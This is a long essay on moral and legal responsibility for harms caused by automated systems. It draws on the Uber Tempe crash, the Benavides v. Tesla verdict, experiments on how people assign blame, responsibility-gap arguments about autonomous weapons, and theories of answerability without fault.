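The software registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had worried that false alarms would make its cars brake violently, so it had built in a one-second delay during which the car neither braked nor warned the operator. After the delay, the car would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow down gently, even though harder braking would have made the impact less severe. The alert sounded with 0.2 seconds left, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

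### The driver and the missing safeguards

The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, had completed three weeks of training and had driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode. Uber's rules required her to watch the road, keep her hands and foot close to the controls, and not use her phone. A camera inside the car showed her looking down toward the bottom of the center console, where she had put her phone, for 34 percent of the time the car was moving. On the previous lap, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight on the same stretch of road. This time she looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up again about one second before it.

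Phone records showed that her account was streaming a television show for the whole trip. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but the tablet's data contradicted her. According to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023), her lawyers later said that the show was playing on the passenger seat while she looked at a work messaging program on a company phone. By either account, she was not watching the road, and the NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start responding and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

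The car had other safeguards, Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking, but Uber disabled both whenever its own software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and nothing determined which command the brakes would follow if the systems conflicted. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash, assuming that its sensors worked perfectly. Volvo's emergency braking prevented the collision in 17 of them and reduced the speed of impact to less than 10 mph in the other three. After Herzberg's death, Uber changed its radar frequency, worked with Volvo on the brakes, and left Volvo's system on, all of which it could presumably have done earlier.

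About five months before the crash, Uber had also cut the crew of each car from two people to one, which let it put more cars on the road. The second person's official job was to take notes, which a new tablet had made easier, but a colleague in the next seat could also have spotted Herzberg or told Vasquez to put her phone away.

Uber had video from inside the cars, but supervisors rarely watched it unless someone had reported a problem. Even so, they caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018, and dismissed nine of them. Uber therefore had good reason to expect that some operator would be looking at a phone when the software failed, even if it could not predict which one. In Carroll Towing, Judge Hand held that a barge owner had to guard against other people's careless work, and Uber had at least as much reason to guard against carelessness it had already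 seen.

### Who was charged

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of operators as contributing factors, along with Arizona's lax supervision of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk, possibly because methamphetamine had impaired her judgment. The agency does not assign fault, although newspapers often treat "probable cause" as a verdict, and federal law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages.

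Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within eleven days. The settlement spared the company a court precedent on liability for self-driving cars (Fortune, 2018). Uber would have had a weak defense, because an employer is normally liable for its employees' carelessness at work.

Prosecutors in Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, had a potential conflict of interest, so they passed the question of Uber's criminal liability to Yavapai County. In March 2019, the Yavapai County prosecutor found "no basis for criminal liability" on the company's part, according to WAMC (2019). The law firm Jones Day (2019) noted that her office did not explain why.

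DW's *Safety driver charged in fatal Uber crash* (2020) reported that prosecutors had charged Vasquez with negligent homicide and that she had pleaded not guilty. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offense of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Her lawyer and the prosecutor both made correct arguments. Her lawyer said that once Uber had left one person alone in each car, a crash was "not a question of if but when". The prosecutor replied that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", which was to keep her eyes on the road.

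### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) argues that the human operator of an automated system can similarly protect the technology's reputation, by taking the blame for failures they had little control over.

One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people aboard. Ice blocked the sensors that measured the plane's speed, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots had to fly by hand amid confusing alarms. One of them pulled the nose up when he should have pushed it down. The controls gave neither pilot any feedback about what the other was doing, and Airbus had already begun replacing that type of sensor on other planes. American headlines focused on the pilots' mistakes.

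Elish doesn't think operators are unfairly blamed after every accident. In the 1980s, a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. The technicians could not have known that anything was wrong, and by the time the public heard about the overdoses, investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. Operators are more likely to be blamed unfairly when an accident makes the news at once and they appear to have been in control. In Tempe, the police chief said within days that Uber was probably not at fault and that she might seek charges against the driver.

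Porter and colleagues add the practical reason that the nearest operator is often the easiest person to sue. They suggest asking whether the operator understood the situation well enough to act differently and could realistically have done so. The Air France pilots had a fair excuse on both points, but Vasquez's is much weaker because she knew the car was experimental, had accepted a clear duty to watch the road, and would probably have had time to brake.

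The duty may not have been entirely feasible. People are bad at monitoring a machine that rarely fails, and they tend to get worse as the machine gets better. The NTSB described prolonged distraction like Vasquez's as a typical effect of automation complacency. An operator whose mind wanders after an hour of empty road and who brakes a second late has failed at something few people can do reliably. But Vasquez chose to stream a show, which was already playing before the car reached a public road. If her lawyers were right, she also chose to read messages.

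She therefore deserves some blame, which is compatible with a modest version of Elish's idea. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), a paper on soldiers who work with AI, accepts that an operator in a moral crumple zone may be partly to blame. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) goes further and says that the Tempe driver absorbed responsibility for a larger system's failure "whether or not the operator's agency contributes to avoiding failure". That qualification is too broad, because whether she could have prevented the death is central to whether blaming her is fair.

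Vasquez was the only person convicted, and that does fit Elish's description. Her guilt did not reduce anyone else's, just as one nurse's failure to check a chart does not excuse another's. As far as the records show, her lapse lasted one evening. The managers had disabled the Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking, removed the second operator and left the videos unwatched. They had months to reconsider, and their decisions affected every car in the fleet.

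### Benavides v. Tesla

The driver in Benavides v. Tesla was a customer, so Tesla was not responsible for his carelessness in the way an employer would have been. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot switched on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph. It hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it.

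The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had failed to give adequate warnings and that Autopilot had a design defect, meaning a fault in a product's design that gives every copy the same avoidable danger. In particular, they said Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for. Tesla blamed McGee, who admitted that he had been careless and had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's cruise control.

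In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned 67 percent of the responsibility to McGee and 33 percent to Tesla. It put the victims' losses at about $129 million, and Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) gives Tesla's share as $19.5 million for Benavides' estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages. The percentages only divided the cost of the injuries, so the jurors could assign Tesla the smaller share and still punish it severely for how badly they thought it had behaved.

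Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which lists the appeal as pending, filed a brief with other business groups in July. They object that the verdict would force car makers to adopt features that are not standard in the industry. The objection is weak if the standard features are inadequate, though a company could fairly complain if it had no way of knowing what a jury would require. According to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to overturn the judgment or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, or about $128 million.

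The jury found Tesla partly responsible even though McGee was obviously careless. No jury ruled on Uber's responsibility, because the company settled the civil claim and prosecutors did not charge it.

### How people assign blame in experiments

Joshua Knobe's best-known experiment, published in 2003, tested how people judge foreseen side effects. He approached 78 people in a Manhattan park and told them about a company chairman who starts a profitable new program. In one version the chairman knows the program will harm the environment, and in the other he knows it will help. In both he says he doesn't care about the environment and only wants the profit. Of the people who heard the harm version, 82 percent said he harmed the environment intentionally, while only 23 percent of those who heard the help version said he helped it intentionally.

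The chairman's attitude is the same in both stories, so the difference must come from the result. Some philosophers regard this as a bias, and others think it shows how the word "intentionally" normally works. Either way, someone who learned that Uber had disabled the Volvo's automatic emergency braking might well say that the company killed Herzberg intentionally, although nobody there wanted anyone to die.

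Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018), in *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, studied cars with two drivers, one who drives and one who can intervene. Each could be a person or a machine. The three experiments had 786, 382 and 586 participants, and in every scenario the car killed a pedestrian.

When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver, with little difference between a person and a machine. When both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less than the person, by about 17 points on a 100-point scale in the first experiment and 13 in the second. A machine driver averaged 68 points of blame with a machine as backup and 57 with a person as backup. These scores combined blame for the car with blame for its manufacturer, so the company was blamed less too. The effect disappeared in the third experiment, in which the drivers had to choose between hitting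 one pedestrian and hitting five.

In a later version, *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), the same researchers count Tempe as a case in which both the human driver and the automated car failed. In an experiment by other researchers, reported in TU Delft's *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, participants also put most of the blame on the driver, even though they recognized that automation had made the crash harder for the driver to avoid.

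Yochanan Bigman and colleagues ran eight studies for *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination* (2023), in which people, including a group of technology workers, read about companies that discriminated against women in hiring. Participants were less outraged when an algorithm rather than a person had made the decisions, mainly because they did not think an algorithm was prejudiced. They were also less inclined to hold the company liable. This is worrying because the women lose the same jobs either way, and one algorithm can reject far more applicants than one prejudiced manager.

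However, people are not always lenient toward machines. Julian De Freitas and colleagues (2025), in *Public Perception and Autonomous Vehicle Liability*, asked 5,351 people in three experiments about accidents that were another driver's fault. Participants held the maker of a blameless self-driving car more liable than the maker of an ordinary car in the same position. Apparently they focused on the self-driving car and imagined ways it could have avoided the collision.

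Machines can also affect how people judge their own conduct. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence Can Increase Dishonest Behaviour* (2025), Nils Köbis and colleagues paid participants according to the die rolls they reported. About 95 percent were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. Only 12 to 16 percent were honest when they could delegate the reporting to a machine by setting it a general goal, such as maximizing profit, probably because they could get the money without telling the machine to lie.

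### Why a survey cannot settle who deserves blame

These experiments help predict how the public and juries will react. Awad and colleagues infer that juries may be too easy on the makers of partly automated cars, and that regulators should therefore set safety standards directly. The Benavides verdict fits their prediction in that the jury assigned the driver the larger share of the blame, but the $243 million award was not lenient. Their case for regulation is still good, because a manufacturer's incentive to build safe cars should not depend on whether a distracted driver is easier to blame.

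Most people can be wrong about whether a person deserves blame. Participants in the Delft experiment recognized that drivers were less able to avoid the crash but still blamed them most. Nearly everyone accepts that blame should depend on what a person could have done, so some of those participants probably judged by a standard they would reject if they thought about it.

The lower score for a machine with a human backup seems inconsistent, since the machine makes the same mistake in both cases, but it could be justified. A human backup might be a better precaution than a second machine with the same weaknesses, and the manufacturer would then deserve less blame. The ratings alone don't show whether participants reasoned this way. This justification would do little to reduce Uber's blame, because Uber knew that some of its human backups were looking at their phones.

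## An autonomous weapon that kills civilians: the argument for a responsibility gap

Rafaela Vasquez was easy to blame because she was sitting in the car and could have braked. Some philosophers argue that when a machine learns from experience and acts without supervision, there may be nobody to blame for the harm it does. Much of the debate is about weapons, but any company whose software hurts people could use the same argument in its defense.

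### Matthias's argument

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) begins with ordinary products. If someone uses a candle properly and burns down the house, the user is responsible. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because candles don't normally explode. Sometimes nobody is responsible. If a technician on Earth is steering a rover across Mars in a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, and the rover falls into a hole, we would call that an accident.

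Now suppose the rover steers itself. It photographs each stretch of ground, records how hard the crossing was, and uses these records to choose its route. If it falls into a hole, the operator did not steer it there, and the programmer can say that the choice depended on what the rover had learned on Mars. Matthias generalizes from cases like this one:

1. A person is to blame for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and had enough control over what happened.
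2. A machine that learns can behave in ways that its makers and operators could neither predict nor control.
3. When such behavior causes harm, the makers and operators are therefore not to blame.
4. The machine is not to blame either.
5. So nobody is to blame.

Matthias spends most of his paper on step 2. A traditional programmer writes every instruction and can find and correct a mistake. A neural network stores what it has learned in a large set of numbers that nobody can read directly, so its developers can only test it. A system that learns by trial and error while in use has to make mistakes to improve, so its maker has to allow them. A person may be unable to supervise such a system if it works too fast or has better information than they do. Matthias concludes that society must either give up these machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face a responsibility gap.

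Some of his other examples are less convincing than the rover. In one, a learning elevator leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, and he misses an important meeting. In another, a robot dog discovers that galloping saves battery power, and it runs into a small child. The manufacturers could not have predicted either event in detail, but they could still have limited what the machines could do. The elevator's maker could have programmed it to answer every call within five minutes, and the dog's maker could have set a speed limit.

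### Sparrow's weapon

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) applies similar reasoning to a war crime. An aircraft controlled by advanced AI bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and want to surrender. It has not malfunctioned or mistaken them for a threat. Perhaps it calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources, or that the bombing would frighten other soldiers. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge. The argument would be the same if the aircraft bombed a village market for similar reasons. Sparrow thinks it is particularly important that someone can be responsible for civilian deaths.

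Sparrow would blame the programmers if they had been negligent. But if they told the army that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets, responsibility passes to whoever sends it into battle anyway. More importantly, an autonomous weapon can make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Blaming them for those choices would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

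The commanding officer is a more promising candidate. An officer who orders artillery fire accepts the risk that a shell will land in the wrong place, and armies prefer to treat autonomous weapons the same way. Sparrow accepts this for existing weapons, but a more advanced weapon would choose its own targets, so the officer's orders would influence its actions without determining them. At some point, he argues, it would be unfair to hold her responsible for decisions she did not control.

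Sparrow rules out holding the machine responsible because nobody could punish it. An army could destroy the aircraft, but he doubts that a machine could suffer in the way punishment requires.

He compares the weapon to a child soldier, who makes real decisions that the officer does not control but is too young to be responsible for them. The comparison supports his argument less than it seems to. If an officer gave rifles to ten-year-olds and sent them into a town, most people would blame her for the killings that followed, precisely because children cannot be trusted with such decisions.

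Sparrow concludes that using these weapons would be unethical. In his view, a war is just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it, because we owe our enemies and their grieving relatives at least that much respect. Requiring a person to approve each attack would avoid the problem for a while, but he expects armies to drop the requirement as combat gets faster and enemies learn to jam the link between the weapon and its operator. Something like this may already have happened. According to *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a handbook chapter, a United Nations panel reported that a Kargu-2 drone in Libya may have hunted down retreating soldiers without any data link to its operator.

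### Four gaps and a desire to punish

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that the problem Matthias described, which they call the culpability gap, is only one of several. In their example, a partly automated car is involved in an avoidable crash, but the driver, the manufacturer, the software suppliers and the regulators all have legitimate excuses, because none of them could individually have predicted or prevented the crash.

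A moral accountability gap arises when people cannot explain their own decisions to each other. For example, a doctor who relies on an AI diagnosis may be unable to tell her patient the reasons for it. A public accountability gap arises when officials cannot explain a decision to citizens, perhaps because a private contractor wrote the software and will not disclose how it works. An active responsibility gap arises when the people who build or use a system do not realize that they have a duty to prevent future harm, or lack the ability or motivation to do so. Soldiers might know the laws of war but break them because they had too little training with a new weapon, or because they cannot resist pressure from their superiors.

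These problems can arise without a machine that learns. Robodebt only averaged people's incomes, but the department did not warn recipients about the averaging, and officials who should have checked the law did not. Better explanations would have helped with the first failure but not the second.

In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, Danaher (2016) describes another mismatch, between people's desire to punish and the absence of anyone who deserves it. People who suffer harm look for a culpable wrongdoer, and many philosophers think they are right to do so. Robots will probably cause more injuries as they become more common, but they are unlikely to deserve punishment. Danaher thinks this retribution gap is much harder to close than gaps in legal liability. An insurer can compensate a bereaved family without having done anything wrong, but nobody can deserve a prison sentence on someone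 else's behalf. If people still want to punish someone, they may pick a scapegoat, probably the nearest operator.

### Whether the commander controls the risk

Himmelreich (2019) rejects the assumption that commanders have no control over whether autonomous weapons inflict harm. *When to Fill Responsibility Gaps* quotes his example, which is more realistic than Sparrow's. A commander orders a drone to patrol a region and attack legitimate targets, and the drone bombs surrendering soldiers because it mistakes them for legitimate targets. She could not choose how the drone classified them, but she could have kept it on the ground or sent it elsewhere.

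Being able to prevent an outcome is not enough to make someone blameworthy for it. A murderer's parents could have prevented the murder by never having a child, but they had no reason to expect it. The commander's position is different if she has reason to think the drone will misidentify people. Her control over the launch makes her responsible only if she also knows, or ought to know, about the risk.

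She can also restrict how the weapon operates after launch. The philosopher Seumas Miller argues that a self-learning weapon's unpredictability need not rule out using it under restricted conditions. A ship's captain might let such a weapon fire only at incoming missiles, far from any civilian vessel, and switch it off after the battle. The captain would not know exactly what the weapon would do, but would have good reason to believe that it could not kill a family at home. A commander who could have imposed similar limits on a drone over a town but did not bother is to blame for leaving them out.

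Sebastian Köhler and colleagues (2018) also doubt that technology creates real gaps. They argue that technology instead makes it harder to tell who should answer for an outcome. If they are right, believing in a gap could do harm by giving people an excuse they don't deserve. Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, considers this the most pressing ethical risk of military AI. He worries less about machines becoming moral agents than about commanders using them as a pretext for giving up their own responsibility for judgment.

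### Unpredictable strikes and predictable totals

In a footnote, Matthias concedes that people can predict a learning machine's behavior statistically. He argues that this does not help answer the question of responsibility, because a statistical fact is no guarantee against errors.

The argument for a responsibility gap overlooks how predictable harm becomes over many strikes. Suppose that each drone strike has an independent 1 in 50 chance of killing civilians. If an army carries out 500 strikes, it should expect ten of them to kill civilians, and there is about a 96 percent chance that the number will be between 4 and 16. If it carries out 50,000, the number will almost certainly be between 900 and 1,100. The commander cannot say which families will die, but she should be able to predict roughly how many strikes will kill civilians. That statistical knowledge is enough for the Hand formula,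 which uses the probability of harm.

One of Matthias's own examples supports this reply. He describes a program that screens for lung cancer in places without an experienced pathologist. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, but this led to more false alarms, which can cause patients great distress and expense. Matthias thinks the programmer is not responsible for the false alarms if everyone knows the program's limitations beforehand. That may well be right, but the programmer knew there would be false alarms and chose them as the less dangerous kind of error, so ignorance is not what excuses him. If he had accepted thousands of false alarms to avoid a single missed cancer, patients could fairly criticize the choice.

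Matthias could object that a machine that keeps learning may have a different error rate next month, but that is a reason to test it again then. Developers can also stop a system from learning after training and release only the version they tested, as they do with many AI systems today. If an army can neither retest its weapon nor stop it from learning, it doesn't know how dangerous the weapon is, and it can deserve blame for deciding to launch it anyway.

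### Whether existing practices are enough

Daniel Tigard argues in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) that believers in the gap have too narrow an idea of responsibility. We may hold people responsible by judging what an action shows about their character, asking for their reasons or imposing a penalty, and one of these can be appropriate when another is not. If a drone kills a family, the surviving relatives can demand to know why the commander sent it and what she has changed since, even if she does not deserve punishment.

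Tigard is right that the relatives still have someone to question. But an explanation is not what Danaher's victims want, and the one they get may be incomplete. The commander can say why she launched the drone, but perhaps not why it classified a wedding party as a military convoy. Existing practices still apply to her, but they give the relatives less than they would get if a human pilot had dropped the bomb.

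### Whether a gap would matter

Other philosophers accept that responsibility gaps exist but deny that they are a serious problem. Bridges sometimes collapse even though their designers and inspectors took every reasonable precaution. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller (2016) think autonomous weapons can fail in the same way. As Santoni de Sio and Mecacci summarize their view, society should reduce both the total risk and the risk to each person, and should set the tolerance for failure as low as technologically feasible. If it does, they think, some deaths will be nobody's fault, but this will not be a moral problem.

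Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that this nearly assumes what it needs to prove. Engineers know what reasonable care means for a bridge, but lawyers are still debating what it means for a system whose behavior depends jointly on its manufacturer, programmers and users.

Peter Königs (2022) sensibly restricts responsibility gaps to harms that did not result from carelessness or malice. *When to Fill Responsibility Gaps* reports that he therefore considers real gaps rare, but objects that there may still be a gap in answerability when nobody deserves blame. Huzeyfe Demirtas (2025) argues that gaps exist but are not morally problematic, and that older technologies raise the same concern.

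Sparrow's case for a ban depends on whether responsibility gaps matter. Suppose that 1 in 20 attacks by soldiers kills civilians, compared with 1 in 50 attacks by drones (these figures are invented). Over 1,000 attacks, soldiers would kill civilians in 50 and drones in 20. If an army gave up its drones so that there would always be somebody to blame, it would kill civilians in 30 more attacks, which is hard to defend as a way of respecting those civilians.

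The comparison assumes that the number of attacks stays the same. If drones are cheap and put no pilots at risk, the army might carry out 3,000 attacks instead of 1,000, and 60 of them would kill civilians. This is the activity-level problem that Shavell identified in negligence law. An army that will never face blame for individual errors also has less reason to reduce them. A gap is therefore harmless only if something else, such as a duty to pay for every civilian death, gives the army a reason to limit both its errors and its attacks.

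### Whether the problem is misdescribed

*Uncovering the gap* (2025) argues that the supposed gap is either the problem of many hands, as in Robodebt, or a question about whether groups can be responsible. In *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*, Veluwenkamp (2025) considers the concept defective and proposes splitting it in two.

The handbook chapter also denies that AI necessarily creates a gap, and it distinguishes a gap from two problems that resemble one. Someone who steps in chewing gum may never learn who dropped it, but somebody did, and that person is to blame. When the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized in 1987, killing nearly 200 people, several people were at fault and it was hard to work out how responsible each was. In both cases more information would solve the problem. In a true responsibility gap, nobody is to blame even when all the facts are known.

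The difference between harm that was nobody's fault and harm for which the person at fault can't be identified matters in practice because companies can easily blur it. If a company kept no record of who approved a system or what the tests showed, outsiders may be unable to identify the person at fault, but someone may still have been at fault. Failing to keep records of a dangerous system is also a fault.

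### When a gap might be welcome

Danaher later argued, in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), that a gap is sometimes good. Some choices are tragic because every option sacrifices something important. A doctor with one ventilator and two patients who need it may feel guilty for years, whichever patient she picks. If a machine made the choice and nobody was responsible for it, she would carry less of that burden. Gogoshin (2024) mentions Danaher's paper as a rare exception in a literature that usually treats gaps as a threat.

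The argument has some appeal, since guilt over an unavoidable death does nobody much good. But tossing a coin would also spare the doctor, and everyone would understand how it worked. The machine's advantage over a coin is that it can consider the patients' chances of survival, but then somebody has probably decided how much those chances should count, and so made part of the tragic choice in advance.

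Danaher's argument also applies only when no option is clearly better than the others, so it cannot excuse an army that could have saved civilians by keeping its drone away from a town.

### When errors become a pattern

Matthias's argument depends on unpredictability, so it gets weaker as the same harm keeps happening. Suppose the manufacturer's tests suggested that 1 strike in 1,000 would kill civilians, but the true rate in combat is 1 in 50. At first the commander has no reason to doubt the tests. But after 150 strikes, about three will have killed civilians. If the tests had been right, the chance of three or more would have been about 1 in 2,000. She now has strong evidence that the drone is much more dangerous than she thought, and if she keeps using it in the same way, she may be reckless.

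The commander will have this evidence only if somebody counts the deaths. If she never investigates her strikes, she could keep believing the manufacturer's figure. But everyone who deploys a learning machine knows that it will make some mistakes, which is a good reason to look for them. If nobody looks, the ignorance is the result of carelessness, and George Sher's reply to the skeptics about blame applies.

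Meta, Uber and the department behind Robodebt each had evidence of the danger in their own records, so they could not plead ignorance for long, if at all. Matthias's argument would not have covered Robodebt, which followed a fixed formula, and the argument would not have helped Meta or Uber much.

A deployer that knows the rate may still be blameless, as vaccine makers usually are, but like them it has to defend its decision by pointing to the benefits and the precautions it took.

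### What may remain

There may still be nobody to blame for the earliest deaths. If the tests were thorough, the first few strikes killed people before anyone could have known that the estimated error rate was wrong. This responsibility gap is real but often smaller than it appears. For example, a manufacturer that tests a drone over empty desert should expect it to make more mistakes in a crowded city.

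An army that knows its drone's error rate can tell a family that 1 strike in 50 goes wrong, but not why the drone targeted their house. So the moral accountability gap can persist after the culpability gap has closed.

The harm may also be out of proportion to anyone's fault. Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps*, defines a gap as a mismatch between the responsibility that leading theories can assign and the amount that strong intuitions suggest someone should bear. By this definition, a gap can exist even when several people are partly to blame. *When to Fill Responsibility Gaps* describes a ship that receives routine, rather sloppy maintenance and then takes an approved but relatively risky route. It sinks, and some of the crew die. The mistakes were small, and no theory makes anyone fully responsible for so much harm.

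Probably no blame is missing in this case. A slightly careless mechanic deserves slight blame, however many people drown. But the crew's families have lost just as much as if he had sunk the ship on purpose, and they may still need compensation or an apology. The paper proposes conditions under which they could call on someone to provide these, even if that person is not fully responsible for the deaths.

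## A lorry driver who was not at fault: responsibility without blame

The standard example of causing a death without deserving blame comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams's essay "Moral Luck", in which a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. *Is Agent-Regret Rational?* (Sussman 2014) describes the driver as sober, attentive and traveling at a safe speed when the child darts out in front of him. Williams thought the driver would feel terrible in a way that even a passenger beside him in the cab would not. He used the term agent-regret for the driver's regret that he killed the child, to distinguish it from a bystander's regret that the child died.

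The driver's friends will tell him that it was not his fault, and they are right to console him. But they expect him to need consoling, and they would be shocked if he agreed at once and went back to planning his weekend.

Part of the explanation may be that a driver who clears himself within a minute can't yet know that he did nothing wrong, and his friends want him to think harder about it. But this doesn't cover every case. If a dashboard camera proved immediately that nobody could have stopped in time, a driver who watched the video and shrugged would still seem callous.

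Sussman asks whether it makes sense for people to reproach themselves for something that was not their fault. Williams admitted that people can punish themselves too much, but he thought it would be insane to insist that a rational person never feel agent-regret. What the driver does probably matters more to the child's parents than what he feels. If he owes them a visit or an explanation that the passenger does not, then someone who causes harm can owe something even when blame would be wrong. Tony Honoré reached a similar conclusion by arguing that people must accept their bad luck along with their good.

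### Taking responsibility

David Enoch agrees with Williams that the driver should feel agent-regret. But he denies that this proves moral luck, the idea that a person's moral standing can depend on things they did not control. In *Being Responsible, Taking Responsibility, and Penumbral Agency* (2011), he distinguishes being responsible for something from taking responsibility for it.

People are responsible for their own actions whether or not they admit it. Other things are too remote for a person to take responsibility for. Enoch, for example, cannot make himself responsible for Thomas Jefferson's ownership of slaves by declaring that he is. He uses the term "penumbral agency" for what lies between these extremes, including the actions of one's country, the actions of one's young children and the uncontrolled consequences of one's own actions. People are not automatically responsible for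 these things, but they can become responsible by an act of will, and sometimes they have a duty to do so.

On this view, the driver is not responsible for the death when it happens, but he ought to take responsibility for it. He acquires that duty by bad luck, but this is no stranger than acquiring a duty to rescue a drowning child by happening to walk past.

It is less clear what the act of will adds. If the driver has a duty to take responsibility, he already owes the parents something, and it would be simpler to say he owes them an explanation and an apology from the start. Enoch could reply that an apology means more from someone who has accepted the death as his to answer for. Taking responsibility too readily can also do harm. If a garage had repaired the lorry's brakes badly, a driver who took responsibility might end the inquiry before anyone looked at the garage.

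### Developers as parents

*Mind the Gap* (Goetze, 2022) applies Enoch's idea to software. Goetze accepts that there may be nobody to blame for what an autonomous system does, which concedes too much when the harm was predictable. But he denies that this frees the people who built the system from all responsibility.

In one of Goetze's examples, a child at a family dinner angrily pours hot gravy into a cousin's lap. The parents did not do it, but we expect them to apologize, check that the cousin is unharmed and help clean up. If they merely scolded the child, as a stranger at the next table might, we would think they misunderstood something about being parents. Goetze says they are morally entangled with the child's behavior, because it is unclear where their agency ends and the child's begins. He thinks the same of dog owners and their dogs, and of employees and their companies. The lorry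 driver is entangled with his own past self, since he cannot help asking what he might have done differently.

Developers are entangled with a system in two ways. They choose its training data, what to reward and when to stop training, so their intentions help shape even behavior they did not foresee. Their profession also puts them in the best position to anticipate harm and correct it. Goetze thinks that if a drone kills a child, its developers should apologize, offer compensation if possible, explain what happened and change the system, or perhaps give up their military contracts. In an earlier paper, *Moral Entanglement*, he separates accepting fault from assuming and fulfilling obligations, which a blameless developer can do without pretending to have been careless.

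The comparison with parents is persuasive, but Goetze's way of measuring entanglement is not. He holds that entanglement is stronger the more the connection matters to a person's identity, so parents owe more for their children than citizens do for their state. By that measure, an engineer who loves her work would owe more to the victims than a colleague who wrote the same code but sees it as just a job. A better measure would be how much each of them shaped the system and how much they can still change.

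### Whether volunteering costs anything

In a related proposal, which he recalls in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), Maximilian Kiener argued that people who helped to build or use an AI system can make themselves answerable for the harm it causes simply by declaring that they are. The declaration works like a promise to help a friend move house, which creates a new duty that the friend can insist on or waive. An engineer who declares herself answerable gives an injured person the right to question her and the power to release her from that duty. Someone with no connection to the system cannot do this, and victims might find the attempt insulting.

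Kiener limits the proposal to answerability because he thinks that blame requires fault and that nobody can come to be at fault by volunteering to take the blame. He was objecting to Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens, who had suggested that a military commander could accept blame in advance for whatever her autonomous weapons did.

A company can announce in a press release that it takes full responsibility and then do nothing. In principle, the announcement gives injured people the right to demand answers. But the company avoids most of the obligation to answer them if it also decides which questions to answer and when it has said enough. The announcement binds the company only if it includes a commitment that outsiders can check, such as a date for publishing the test results.

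Volunteering also attracts the wrong people. *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* (2023) recommends that people in health care take on the responsibility that a gap leaves unassigned, and mentions a radiologist who defers to an opaque system. A conscientious radiologist might well volunteer while the manager who bought the system keeps quiet. If volunteering became normal, colleagues who declined would look bad even if they had less to answer for than the manager. Kiener's best remedy is to make answerability a condition of certain positions. Anyone who wants to command autonomous weapons or run a hospital's diagnostic software would have to agree in advance to answer for the harm these systems cause. This puts the burden on people who have power over the system and who can turn down the job.

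### When everyone must answer

In his later work, Kiener argues that the lorry driver is answerable without having to volunteer. A person is strictly morally answerable for a harm if two conditions hold:

1. They caused the harm or contributed to it.
2. They had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind.

The driver hit the child, and all drivers must guard against hitting pedestrians, so he meets both conditions for responsibility even though he drove perfectly. As with strict liability, responsibility here does not require fault. However, he owes the parents an answer, though not necessarily money, and he can avoid blame by showing that he took care.

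Kiener relies on John Gardner's idea that when people fail to do what they had reason to do, that reason becomes a reason to do the next best thing. A father who can't take his children to the beach today should take them tomorrow, or at least say sorry. The driver had reason to keep the child safe, and the next best thing is to face the parents. They can ask him to acknowledge his part, to describe what happened and what precautions he took, and to assure them that he respects other people's safety. Even if they already know that he was careful, they are entitled to hear it from him.

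David Shoemaker disagrees with Kiener. He thinks people are answerable only for things that reflect their judgment, and the child's death does not reflect the driver's judgment. He could still accept that a decent driver would visit the parents. They disagree about whether the parents have a right to an answer. Kiener is more convincing here, because a driver who refused to speak to the parents would wrong them and not merely be unkind.

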